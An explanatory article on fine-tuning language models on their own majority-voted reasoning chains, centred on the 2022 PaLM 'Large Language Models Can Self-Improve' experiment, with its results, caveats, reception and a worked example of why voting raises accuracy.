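# Fine-tuning language models on their own majority-voted reasoning (2022–2023)

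## Reasoning chains, majority votes and self-training

Majority-vote fine-tuning trains a language model on solutions that the same model has written. A researcher gives the model questions without answers, has it write several solutions to each, and finds the final answer that most of the solutions reach. The researcher then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on the solutions that reached that answer, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. Nobody tells the model whether an answer is right. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. All the ingredients of its method existed by the spring of 2022.

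### Reasoning chains

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. If a user prompts the model for only the answer to an arithmetic problem, the model must produce it in a token or two.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before answering. They placed eight worked examples in front of the question, each with a few sentences of reasoning between its question and its answer, and the model continued the pattern. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), accuracy on a set of school word problems rose from 17.9%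 to 56.9%. The gain depended on model size, and accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM went from 4.9% to 4.1%. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical chains, so a small model may produce few chains worth using to train it.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered, using LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. It scored 6.5% without a chain and 14.3% with one. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which added tokens but no reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So the extra computation alone does not explain the gain, and the steps have to come before the answer. The worked examples turned out to be optional. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) obtained chains without them by adding "Let's think step by step" before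 the answer.

A chain of reasoning can be faulty even when its answer is right. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in the correct answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence. The sample was small and came from problems with numeric answers, which are hard to get right by chance. A faulty chain on a yes-or-no question will end in the right answer far more often.

### GSM8K, greedy decoding and temperature

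The word problems in these experiments come from GSM8K, the main test in most of the work on majority-vote fine-tuning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The solver must work out how much she makes per day, which is $18.

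Every GSM8K problem has a single number as its answer, so a program can score a response by comparing the number at the end of the chain with the reference answer, the correct answer supplied with the dataset. The program doesn't check the rest of the chain, but the chain still affects accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the human-written solutions and reached 20.6%. When they trained it to output only the final answer, accuracy fell to 5.2%. The dataset also has a few flaws. Workers who re-solved a sample of the finished problems still disagreed on 1.7% of them.

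Wei and colleagues scored one chain per question, and they produced it by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Greedy decoding gives the same chain every time. To get different chains for the same question, a researcher has to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first computes a score $u_i$ for each token $i$. As Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula, the probability of drawing token $i$ at temperature $t$ is

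$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k/t)}.$$

At $t = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two of them, so a token that was 1.5 times as likely as another becomes 2.25 times as likely. As $t$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Lower temperatures tend to give better text but less variety. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 when the model generated one solution per problem and 0.7 when it generated a hundred.

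### The majority vote

For a question with one right answer, variety looks like a nuisance, and researchers had generally used greedy decoding for reasoning tasks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found a use for the variety. Their method, which they first circulated in March 2022, samples $m$ chains for a question, discards the reasoning, and takes the most frequent final answer:

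$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a),$$

where $a_j$ is the answer at the end of chain $j$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. They named this self-consistency. "Majority vote" is the common name, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other and can have less than half.

The duck problem is their own example. Greedy decoding gave $14 because the model added the eggs eaten to the eggs baked and treated the total, seven, as the number sold. Five sampled chains gave $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18. The majority answer was $18, which is correct.

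Taking a majority vote over 40 sampled chains per question, instead of using a single chain, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA and from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM, without any training or new information about the problems. More samples almost always helped, with diminishing returns by about 40. On a GPT-3 model, Wang and colleagues also tried selecting the sampled chain with the highest average probability per token. This helped much less, so agreement between chains evidently carries information about correctness that the probability of a single chain does not.

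The vote share is the fraction of sampled chains that end in the winning answer. In the duck example it is three out of five, or 0.6. Wang and colleagues found that winning answers with a larger vote share tended to be right more often on GSM8K, and they proposed treating a low share as a sign that the model is unsure. This correlation is the key finding for majority-vote fine-tuning because it offers a way to rank a model's answers by likely correctness without reference answers.

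### Why agreement tracks correctness, and when it fails

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that majority voting works because correct reasoning chains agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. A problem usually has several valid routes to the same answer. But if one chain makes a multiplication error and another leaves out a quantity, they are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number.

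Suppose a sampled chain reaches the correct answer to a question with probability $p$ and each wrong answer $w$ with probability $q_w$. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so a large vote returns the correct answer whenever $p$ is larger than the largest $q_w$, even if $p$ is below one half. For example, if $p$ is 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, a single chain fails 70% of the time, but a vote over many chains almost never fails.

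The vote fails when one wrong answer is more probable than the right one. More samples then make the wrong answer more certain to win, and its vote share can be high. People usually describe this as a problem of correlated errors. The samples are separate random draws, but they all come from one model, so a misreading the model is prone to will appear in chain after chain. There is a hint of this in the duck example, where the sampled chain that ended in 14 made the same mistake as the greedy one.

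Cobbe and colleagues printed a clearer case among their example solutions. Bob has $27,000 to spend on books for three schools, and 100 books cost $500. Four solutions, from models of two sizes, all divide 27,000 by 500 to get 54, but then fail to account for this being the number of 100-book bundles. Two of the four give the same wrong answer, 18 books per school instead of 1,800. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they do show that a tempting mistake can lead different solutions to the same wrong answer.

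How much a majority vote helps also depends on the form of the question. Wrong answers to a GSM8K problem can scatter over many numbers, but wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same, so the vote helps only if the model is right more than half the time. The gains that Wang and colleagues measured for LaMDA loosely fit this pattern. The vote added about 10 points on GSM8K and between 2 and 5 on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, and CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice. But it also added 9 points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, so the number of possible answers only partly explains the gains.

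Wang and colleagues also found that voting brought almost no gain on tasks where a model's single-answer accuracy was near zero or at chance. When they prompted LaMDA to write bare equations instead of sentences, it solved 5.0% of GSM8K with one chain and 6.5% with a vote over 40 chains. They attributed the small gain to the equations being short, which leaves little room for the chains to differ.

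### Self-training and pseudo-labels

Training a model on its own answers, known as self-training, is much older than language models. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, trace it to work by Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995. In the classic version, a researcher trains a classifier on a few human-labelled examples, runs it on many unlabelled ones, and trains it again with its own predictions as the labels. Predictions that training treats as correct in this way are called pseudo-labels. Since some of them are wrong, researchers usually keep only those that the classifier makes with high confidence, as Bank, Greenfeld and Hyams (2017) did for image classification in *Improved Training for Self Training by Confidence Assessments*. In majority-vote fine-tuning, the winning answer is the pseudo-label, and the vote share can serve as the measure of confidence.

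A long-standing worry about self-training is that the model will reinforce its own errors. Training on a wrong pseudo-label makes the model more confident in the mistake, so the mistake is more likely to pass the filter next time. Researchers call this confirmation bias. According to *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023), it keeps the pseudo-labels from getting more accurate, so performance levels off after a few iterations. In experiments in *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the bias grew abruptly as the number of human labels fell. Majority-vote fine-tuning seems to be the worst case, since it uses no human labels for the questions it trains on. But this comparison may be too pessimistic, because a large pretrained model starts with far more knowledge than a classifier trained on a few labelled images.

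Wu and colleagues showed mathematically that, in linear regression, training a model on its own unfiltered predictions can first improve it and then make it worse. Each iteration fits a new model to fresh inputs labeled with the previous model's predictions. Refitting averages out some of the random noise that the first model picked up from its data, but it also loses a little of the true signal. When the signal is strong, the noise disappears faster than the signal, so the error falls at first and then rises as the lost signal accumulates. Their procedure has no confidence filter or reasoning chains, so the result can't be used to estimate how many iterations a language model could go through before getting worse.

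### Tuning a model to agree with itself

Before anyone fine-tuned on majority-voted chains, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a language model to agree with itself. They used T0, an existing model trained on many prompted tasks, and applied their method to classification tasks it had not seen. A model's answer often changes with the wording of the prompt, so they took several wordings of each task, drew a pseudo-label from the model's prediction under one wording, and trained the model to give that label under another, without using any correct answers. The 3-billion-parameter T0 improved on 9 of 11 datasets, by as much as 10.6 points. In a control, they trained the model under each wording only on its own predictions for that wording. On the dataset with the largest gain, the control raised the score only from 64.6% to 64.9%,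 while training for agreement across wordings raised it to 75.2%.

A model can satisfy the objective perfectly by giving every input the same label, and Zhou and colleagues saw runs collapse in this way. They limited the damage by training only a small number of added parameters and by using Fleiss' kappa to choose when to stop. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce given how often each label occurs, so a model that gives every input the same label gets no credit.

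Even with that correction, agreement did not reliably track accuracy on some datasets. On WSC, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. On the first part of ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, kappa fell and accuracy rose by nearly 4 points. Zhou and colleagues blamed the WSC failure on the choice of stopping point, since the model had improved earlier in the same run. The method would have beaten the untrained T0 on all 11 datasets if labelled examples had been used to choose the stopping point, but the training signal alone did not show that the WSC run had gone wrong.

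In these experiments, T0 produced only labels, with no reasoning. The majority vote provided richer training data, because each winning answer comes with several written derivations. Wang and colleagues described their method as a way to collect useful rationales from a model, and in the conclusion to the final version of their paper they suggested using the vote to generate fine-tuning data. This was partly to save computation, since a vote over 40 chains takes about 40 times as much as one chain, and a model trained on the votes might give the better answer in a single run. Huang and colleagues, including Wang, tried this on PaLM and published the result in October 2022.

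## The 2022 experiment on PaLM-540B

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on its own majority-voted reasoning for the training questions of six existing datasets, without using the reference answers. They released a preprint in October 2022 and published a revised version in December 2023 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. The accuracy figures for PaLM are the same in both versions, but the claims about them are more cautious in the revised one.

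### From questions to training data

PaLM generated 32 reasoning chains for each training question at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 256 tokens per chain. The prompt began with a few worked examples, which for GSM8K were the eight that Wei and colleagues had used. Each example ended with "The answer is" and the answer. PaLM's chains followed the same pattern, so a program could extract their final answers. The majority answer over the 32 chains became the pseudo-label. Huang and colleagues put every chain that reached this answer into the training set, whereas Wang and colleagues had used the same vote at test time and kept only the answer.

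In the paper's example, Stefan's family orders a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, and leaves a 20% tip. The model has to find the total. One reasoning chain adds the appetizer to the entrees to get $90 and multiplies by 1.2, which gives $108. Another calculates an $18 tip on the $90 and adds it, which also gives $108. A third mentions the appetizer but leaves it out of the calculation, adds a tip to the $80 for the entrees, and gets $96. Because $108 wins the vote two to one, the model is trained on the two different derivations of the correct total, and the faulty chain is discarded.

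Huang and colleagues call the selected solutions "high-confidence" in their abstract, but they set no minimum vote share in the main experiments. A question whose winning answer got only 6 of the 32 votes still added those 6 reasoning chains to the training set, while one whose winning answer got 30 votes added 30. The vote share therefore acted as a weight, so questions on which PaLM's answers agreed less counted for less.

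Each chain became four training samples. Two had the whole chain as the target output, and two had only the final answer. In each pair, one sample included worked examples before the question and the other did not. When the target was a chain and there were no examples, the prompt ended with Kojima's "Let's think step by step". Huang and colleagues mixed the formats so that the model wouldn't overfit to one style of prompt or answer.

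Sampling 32 chains for each of GSM8K's 7,500 training questions gives 240,000 chains and at most 960,000 training samples. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM for 10,000 steps with 32 samples per step, or 320,000 samples in all, so it probably trained on many of the samples once and never on others. For DROP and ANLI, they reduced the computation by using subsets of 5,000 questions.

### Vote share and accuracy

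The method relies on the majority answer usually being right. To check this, Huang and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the majority answer against its vote share on the GSM8K training questions. They used the reference answers only for this plot, not to select chains. Accuracy rose with vote share, so wrong majority answers tended to have fewer chains supporting them and made up a smaller share of the training set than of the majority answers.

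In the preprint, the plot's caption describes the vote share as "well calibrated", which would mean, for example, that majority answers with a vote share of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. In the EMNLP version, Huang and colleagues replaced this phrase with a statement that language models are not perfectly calibrated, although calibration improves with size. The weaker claim is enough for majority-vote fine-tuning, which only requires accuracy to rise with vote share.

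The paper shows the plot only for GSM8K, where wrong answers can be spread over many numbers. ANLI has three possible answers, so if every chain ends in one of them, the winner has at least 11 of the 32 votes. A wrong winner then adds at least 11 chains with wrong answers to the training set. Before training, PaLM's majority answer was right on only 63.4% of the test questions in ANLI-A3, the hardest part of the dataset. If the training questions were about as difficult, more than a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Training still improved the model on ANLI-A3, so the method can work even when many of the labels are wrong.

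### Results on six datasets

The six datasets cover three kinds of task. GSM8K and DROP require arithmetic. DROP questions are about a passage of text, and one asks how many touchdown passes a quarterback threw to players other than a named receiver. ARC-c (the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice questions, mostly on elementary science. In ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, the model reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

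Huang and colleagues applied the method to each dataset separately. They tested PaLM before and after training in three ways: with a prompt for the answer alone, with one reasoning chain per question, and with a majority vote. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training, along with the best earlier results listed in the preprint.

| | GSM8K | DROP | ARC-c | OpenBookQA | ANLI-A2 | ANLI-A3 |
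| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 17.9 → 32.2 | 60.0 → 71.7 | 87.1 → 87.2 | 84.4 → 92.0 | 55.8 → 64.8 | 55.8 → 66.9 |
| One chain | 56.5 → 73.5 | 70.6 → 76.2 | 85.2 → 88.3 | 86.4 → 93.0 | 58.9 → 65.3 | 60.6 → 67.3 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 → 82.1 | 78.2 → 83.0 | 88.7 → 89.8 | 90.0 → 94.4 | 64.5 → 66.5 | 63.4 → 67.9 |
| Best earlier result | 82.3 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 91.0 | 64.9 | 66.0 |

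One reason to train on the votes was to get the accuracy of a vote while generating only one chain. On GSM8K, a single chain from the trained model scored 73.5%, close to the 74.4% from the untrained model's vote. On OpenBookQA and both parts of ANLI, a single chain from the trained model beat the untrained model's vote, by 3.9 points on ANLI-A3, so the training did more than reproduce the vote's accuracy in one chain.

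Voting also helped less after training. On GSM8K, it improved on single-answer accuracy by 17.9 points before training and 8.6 points after. On ANLI-A3, the gain fell from 2.8 points to 0.6. This would be expected if training makes the chains more alike, because voting corrects fewer errors when the chains already agree. Even so, accuracy with voting rose on every dataset. On GSM8K, the trained model needed only 5 chains to beat the untrained model's vote over 32.

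The headline gain, from 74.4% to 82.1%, is in majority-vote accuracy and is much smaller than the 17-point gain for single chains. Wang and colleagues had also got 74.4% by voting over 40 chains, while the trained model voted over 32. More chains help a little, so the difference in chain count probably doesn't favor the trained model.

ARC-c gained the least from fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points for direct answers and 1.1 points for majority voting, and without error bars the 0.1-point change can't be distinguished from noise. Before fine-tuning, PaLM already got 87.1% of the questions right when it answered directly and did slightly worse when it wrote out one chain of reasoning, so training on reasoning didn't have much to add. But a high starting point can't be the whole explanation, since direct-answer accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 84.4% to 92.0%.

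In the preprint, Huang and colleagues stressed that their results were at or near the state of the art. The fine-tuned model beat the best earlier results on ARC-c, OpenBookQA and both parts of ANLI. It fell just short on GSM8K, where the leading system used a trained verifier, and on DROP, where the leading system had trained on reference answers. The four results it beat came from two earlier papers by Wang, a co-author of the preprint. The ARC-c result, 88.7% with majority voting, is also the score the table lists for PaLM before fine-tuning. For the EMNLP version, Huang and colleagues removed the row of earlier results and the abstract's state-of-the-art claim.

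### Datasets that PaLM had not trained on

To test whether the training would also help on datasets it hadn't used, Huang and colleagues trained one model on the combined chains from all six datasets and evaluated it on six others, with one chain per question. Accuracy rose on all six new datasets. The table also shows which worked examples were in the prompt, because some of the new datasets shared their examples with the training datasets.

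| Dataset | Task | Worked examples | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | Algebra, multiple choice | Its own | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions | Its own | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | Its own | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | Same as GSM8K | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| ANLI-A1 | Relation between two texts | Same as ANLI-A2 and A3 | 68.8 | 79.2 |
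| MNLI (two development sets) | Relation between two texts | Same as ANLI-A2 and A3 | 72.0 / 74.0 | 81.8 / 82.2 |

Huang and colleagues called all six datasets "out-of-domain", but two of them closely resembled the training data. ANLI-A1 is the easier first part of a dataset whose other two parts were in the training mixture, and MNLI has the same task and prompt. These two had by far the largest gains, between 8 and 10 points. The gains were 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points on AQuA, StrategyQA and RTE, which Huang and colleagues themselves described as significantly different from the training data. They concluded that the model's overall reasoning ability had improved. The figures are consistent with that, but at least as consistent with the model getting much better at the tasks it practiced and slightly better at others.

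### Reasoning chains or just answers?

The gain could have come from training on the majority answers alone, without the reasoning chains. To test this, Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K training with only the two formats that have a bare answer as the target. Single-chain accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, compared with 73.5% for the full mixture, so adding the chains accounted for about 12 of the 17 points gained.

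The EMNLP version added a run to the preprint's experiments. This run used only one format, in which worked examples come before the question and the target is a full chain of reasoning, and it reached 69.4%. One format with reasoning did much better than two without it, and training on a mix of formats added another 4 points. Huang and colleagues attributed the 4-point difference to overfitting when the model is trained on a single style of prompt.

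In the same runs, when the prompt asked for a bare answer, the model trained only on bare answers scored 23.6%. Surprisingly, the model trained only on full chains scored higher, at 29.2%. The accuracy figures are consistent with two explanations. Training on chains may improve the computation a model does before it produces its first token, or it may have led the model to sometimes write a chain even when the examples in the prompt had none.

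Huang and colleagues changed the abstract when they reported the new run. In 2022 they wrote that fine-tuning on reasoning was critical for self-improvement, and in 2023 that fine-tuning on "diverse reasoning paths" was critical. The ablation supports the earlier wording better. It varies the format of the samples, but it has no run with just one chain per question, which a test of diverse paths would need.

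### Training on questions the model wrote

Majority-vote fine-tuning still requires questions, though not their answers, and people had written the ones in GSM8K. Huang and colleagues also tried having PaLM generate most of the questions. They took 10 real GSM8K questions, repeatedly put several of them in random order into a prompt, and had PaLM continue with new ones. PaLM then answered each new question multiple times, and they kept only the questions whose most common answer had a high share of the votes. The vote thus filtered out questions as well as reasoning chains, unlike in the main experiment.

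| Training questions for GSM8K | One chain | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained PaLM) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| Written by PaLM | 66.2 | 78.1 |
| Written by people | 73.5 | 82.1 |

PaLM's own questions gave a little over half of the single-chain gain and about half of the voted gain. The shortfall could have several causes. Questions generated from 10 examples may resemble each other, and some may make no sense. The filter, which selects for a high vote share, also favors easy questions that PaLM already answers consistently and has less to learn from.

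In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the human-written worked examples in the prompt with ones PaLM wrote itself, using "Let's think step by step" and greedy decoding. That method alone gets only 43.0% of GSM8K right, so many of the examples were probably wrong. Yet with these examples and a majority vote over 40 chains, PaLM scored 74.2%, almost the same as the 74.4% with human-written examples. A 40-chain vote using only "Let's think step by step" scored 70.1%. The researchers attributed the result to the variety of the examples, since they spread 80 of them over 20 prompts, whereas Wei and colleagues had used the same eight every time. The paper lists the 74.2% among its contributions, next to the fine-tuning results, but this experiment involved no fine-tuning, so the score reflects only better prompting.

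### Did the method really use no labels?

The experiment used no reference answers to the training questions when choosing the reasoning chains or fine-tuning the model, but human knowledge of the right answers did come in at other points.

The most direct human input was the prompt. For every dataset, people had written worked examples with reasoning and correct answers: eight for GSM8K, six for ANLI, four each for ARC-c and OpenBookQA, and three for each part of DROP, which Huang and colleagues had split into football and other passages. Eight labelled problems are very few compared with the 7,500 answers that ordinary supervised training on GSM8K would use, but they shaped every chain in the training set because PaLM imitated their way of breaking up a problem. The experiment in which PaLM wrote its own examples suggests that human-written ones weren't indispensable on GSM8K. Huang and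 colleagues did not fine-tune on chains from those prompts, so the gain from training without any human-written examples is unknown.

The training questions also provided information. The GSM8K training problems came from the same collection as the test problems, and all of them had a single numeric answer. Majority voting is meaningful only for questions with a definite answer, which questions collected from user conversations or the web might not have. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 66.2% when PaLM wrote its own questions, which gives a rough idea of how much the human-written ones helped, though even that run started from 10 real problems.

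Huang and colleagues used scores on the evaluation questions to choose the temperature for the trained model's votes. They tried 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 on GSM8K and DROP, found that 1.2 was best on both, and used it for all six datasets. The caption in the EMNLP version labels these as test-set scores. (For DROP this must mean the development set, because the test answers aren't public.) Researchers usually choose such settings on separate questions, because reporting the best of four scores makes a method look slightly better than it is. The untrained model had no such advantage in these experiments, because its temperature of 0.7 came from Wang and colleagues.

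This is a small flaw. The scores in the temperature plot range only from around 80% to around 83%, so the trained model would have beaten the untrained vote on both datasets at every temperature Huang and colleagues tried. For the other four datasets, they used a temperature that wasn't chosen on those datasets. The single-chain results don't depend on the temperature, because the model used greedy decoding there. Huang and colleagues attributed the rise in the best temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 after training to a drop in the entropy of the model's outputs, which means that training had concentrated probability on fewer continuations. The trained model then needs more randomness to produce chains that differ enough for a vote to be useful.

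"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" also gives no reason for stopping after 10,000 steps. The T0 runs of Zhou and colleagues had shown that the stopping point can matter a great deal. Using the same number of steps for all datasets leaves less room to tune the stopping point, but anyone applying the method to a new task without labels would still have to guess when to stop.

The method needs no reference answers for the questions it trains on, which is a fairer description than "without labels" because people still had to write a handful of solutions per task. That is considerably less work than writing thousands.

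Huang and colleagues reported only one round. They sampled chains from the original PaLM, trained the model on them and measured the result, without sampling again from the trained model. The experiment therefore does not show whether a second round would add anything, although "self-improve" in the title can suggest a loop. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) later examined reinforcement learning with majority votes. The model at first performed about as well as one trained on reference answers, but longer training could make its performance collapse. The paper suggested using a small labelled set to decide when to stop.

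All the main results also come from one very large model. In a limitations section added for EMNLP, Huang and colleagues wrote that the method probably works best with large models because it depends on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Their trial with UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, produced much smaller gains.

### Reception

The paper first appeared anonymously on OpenReview, a site that hosts papers for peer review. About a week later, a reader posted the abstract on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, under the title *Paper: Large Language Models Can Self-improve*. One commenter guessed from the model's 540 billion parameters that the paper came from Google.

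In issue 308 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2022) called the results "mindblowing" and an example of a capabilities overhang, meaning that existing models can do more than they appear to and that people mostly need to find ways to draw it out. The GSM8K figures largely support this view. PaLM could already reach 74.4% by voting before any training, and training mostly let it achieve similar accuracy, 73.5%, with one chain instead of many. Voting accuracy also rose to 82.1% after training, which is harder to describe as an overhang.

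The sharpest criticism on LessWrong was that "self-improvement" was a new name for semi-supervised learning, a decades-old method. The critic cited an image classifier trained in 2019 on its own averaged predictions, and a language model trained on its own most confident paraphrases. Another reader added AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which had trained on its own high-confidence predictions. A reply pointed out that semi-supervised learning starts from a small set of labelled examples, while the paper's method trains on none.

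The reply is right about the definition, although the worked examples in the prompt serve a similar purpose to a small labelled set. The critic also misread the experiment, thinking that reference answers had determined which explanations to keep. But the critic's broader point holds, because the method is a form of self-training, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint. They added training on reasoning chains and using agreement between chains to measure confidence. Their ablation indicates that the chains were responsible for most of the gain on GSM8K, so the method is more than self-training under a new name.

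Other readers disagreed about what the result meant for AI safety. One welcomed it, arguing that if models are going to improve themselves, it is better that they do so through text people can read. Training moves a model toward producing chains like those in the training set, so a developer can read the set beforehand to see the direction of the change. The commenter also liked that researchers could study the failures of self-improvement in systems too weak to be dangerous, but conceded that the effects might compound over several rounds. Reading the training set would quickly reveal a strange new style of reasoning, but a wrong majority answer on GSM8K looks like any other solution, and a reader would have to solve the problem again to notice it.

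Another commenter in the LessWrong thread compared the method to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for building capable AI systems that stay under human control. In that proposal, a developer lets simulated humans reason about a problem at length, trains a new model to give their conclusions directly, and repeats. Majority-vote fine-tuning has the same two steps, but uses 32 reasoning chains and a vote instead of the long deliberation. The commenter thought skeptics of the proposal could now look for its weaknesses by experiment. A single round on school-level questions is weak evidence about whether the model stays trustworthy as the steps repeat, which is the hard part of the proposal.

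A more skeptical commenter compared the method to an elementary school child who learns math alone by practicing whatever feels right, and who might neglect weak skills and reinforce bad ones. Another reader replied that learners with some basic competence can judge their own attempts, as mathematicians do when they check a proof formally. That example fits poorly, because PaLM had no way to check a chain and could only count how many other chains reached the same answer. The worry about neglected skills also has some basis, since the questions PaLM answered least consistently supplied the fewest chains. Accuracy rose on all six datasets, so the training evidently helped more than it hurt on average, but the model may have gotten worse on particular kinds of question.

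One commenter expected that human-written fine-tuning data would become less of a bottleneck and that models could reach the same performance with a tenth of the parameters, which would bring advanced AI somewhat closer. The second expectation came from a side experiment that trained smaller versions of PaLM on reasoning chains generated by the largest. Using a smaller model lowers running costs, but someone must first build and run the large one. Another commenter thought that companies without large private datasets, such as Anthropic, stood to benefit.

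The word "self-improvement" also caused some confusion. One reader recalled that in the AI safety debates of the 2010s it had usually meant an AI redesigning its own architecture, which does not happen here. Another asked whether the reported gains came from one iteration or were the most that any number of iterations could achieve. This reader thought the smaller gain from self-generated questions hardly mattered if repeating the process would add more each time.

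The reader who recalled the older debates found it "bizarre" that the method worked, since it only narrows the model's range of outputs and yet moves them toward the truth. Another commenter argued that fine-tuning adds no outside information apart from the prompt, so the gain must come from making an inconsistent picture of the world more consistent. If the picture is already roughly right, removing the contradictions should make it more accurate. This is not true in general, because Zhou and colleagues had already seen T0 become more consistent and less accurate on WSC. It could still be true of PaLM on GSM8K, where the model's most common answer was right about three times out of four before fine-tuning.

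## Why training on majority answers can raise accuracy

PaLM generated every chain in its own training set, and it had no labels showing which ones were right, so it isn't obvious where the improvement came from. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, state the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. (Their first author is a different Huang from the one who led the PaLM experiment.) They develop the common explanation that a model can hold information that takes a lot of computation to extract. Sampling 40 chains and counting the answers extracts some of it, and training on the chains that reached the most common answer can make the model give that answer in a single chain.

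### An example with three questions

Suppose each reasoning chain a model writes has a 60% chance of reaching the correct answer to question A, and a 40% chance for question B. Its wrong answers to A and B vary widely, so no single wrong answer is common. On question C, each chain has a 30% chance of reaching the correct answer and a 50% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer.

A single chain is then right 43% of the time, averaged over the three questions. A vote over many chains gets A and B right and C wrong, so its accuracy is 67%.

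From 32 chains per question, majority-vote fine-tuning would keep about 19 for A, 13 for B and 16 for C, and all 16 for C would be wrong. A model that learned to reproduce the kept chains perfectly would always answer A and B correctly and would always give the same wrong answer to C. Its accuracy would be two thirds with either one chain or a vote, because all its chains for a question would give the same answer. The model would have learned no new facts, but its accuracy would rise a lot on A and B, where its most common answer was already right, and fall from 30% to zero on C.

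In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's filtered outputs minus that of its unfiltered outputs. Here it is 0.67 minus 0.43, or about 0.23. One round of training improves the model by at least this gap, minus whatever the model fails to learn from the filtered data. The gap can be negative. If all three questions were like C, filtering would cut accuracy from 0.3 to zero.

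Requiring a minimum vote share seems like an obvious way to get rid of C. The table shows the probability that a single chain is right after perfect training with different thresholds, assuming the model doesn't change on questions that contribute no chains to the training set.

| | A | B | C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| No threshold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
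| Threshold 0.45 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

A threshold of 0.45 throws out B, whose winning answer is correct, and keeps C, whose winning answer is wrong. Nearly half of the training chains are then wrong, up from a third without a threshold. A threshold of 0.55 leaves only A, so every training chain is correct, but the model gains less than it would from the noisier full set.

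Thresholds usually work better on real data than in this contrived example. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports vote counts for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of math problems, and the chance that the majority answer was right fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell. A threshold would therefore improve the labels on average, although it can't distinguish questions like B from questions like C. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so questions like C are probably most common where a model has the most to learn.

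Sampling more chains doesn't rescue C either. With 32 chains, the correct answer would win the vote by luck about one time in ten, and with 64 about one time in thirty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss the most probable answer. For a question with two possible answers, where a chain is right with probability $\rho$, a vote over $m$ chains misses the more probable answer with probability at most

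$$\exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right).$$

This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. If the most probable answer is wrong, though, the error generally can't be detected without outside information, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Assuming only two possible answers would also give B a wrong majority, so the assumption makes voting look worse than it is on GSM8K.

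### The fixed point

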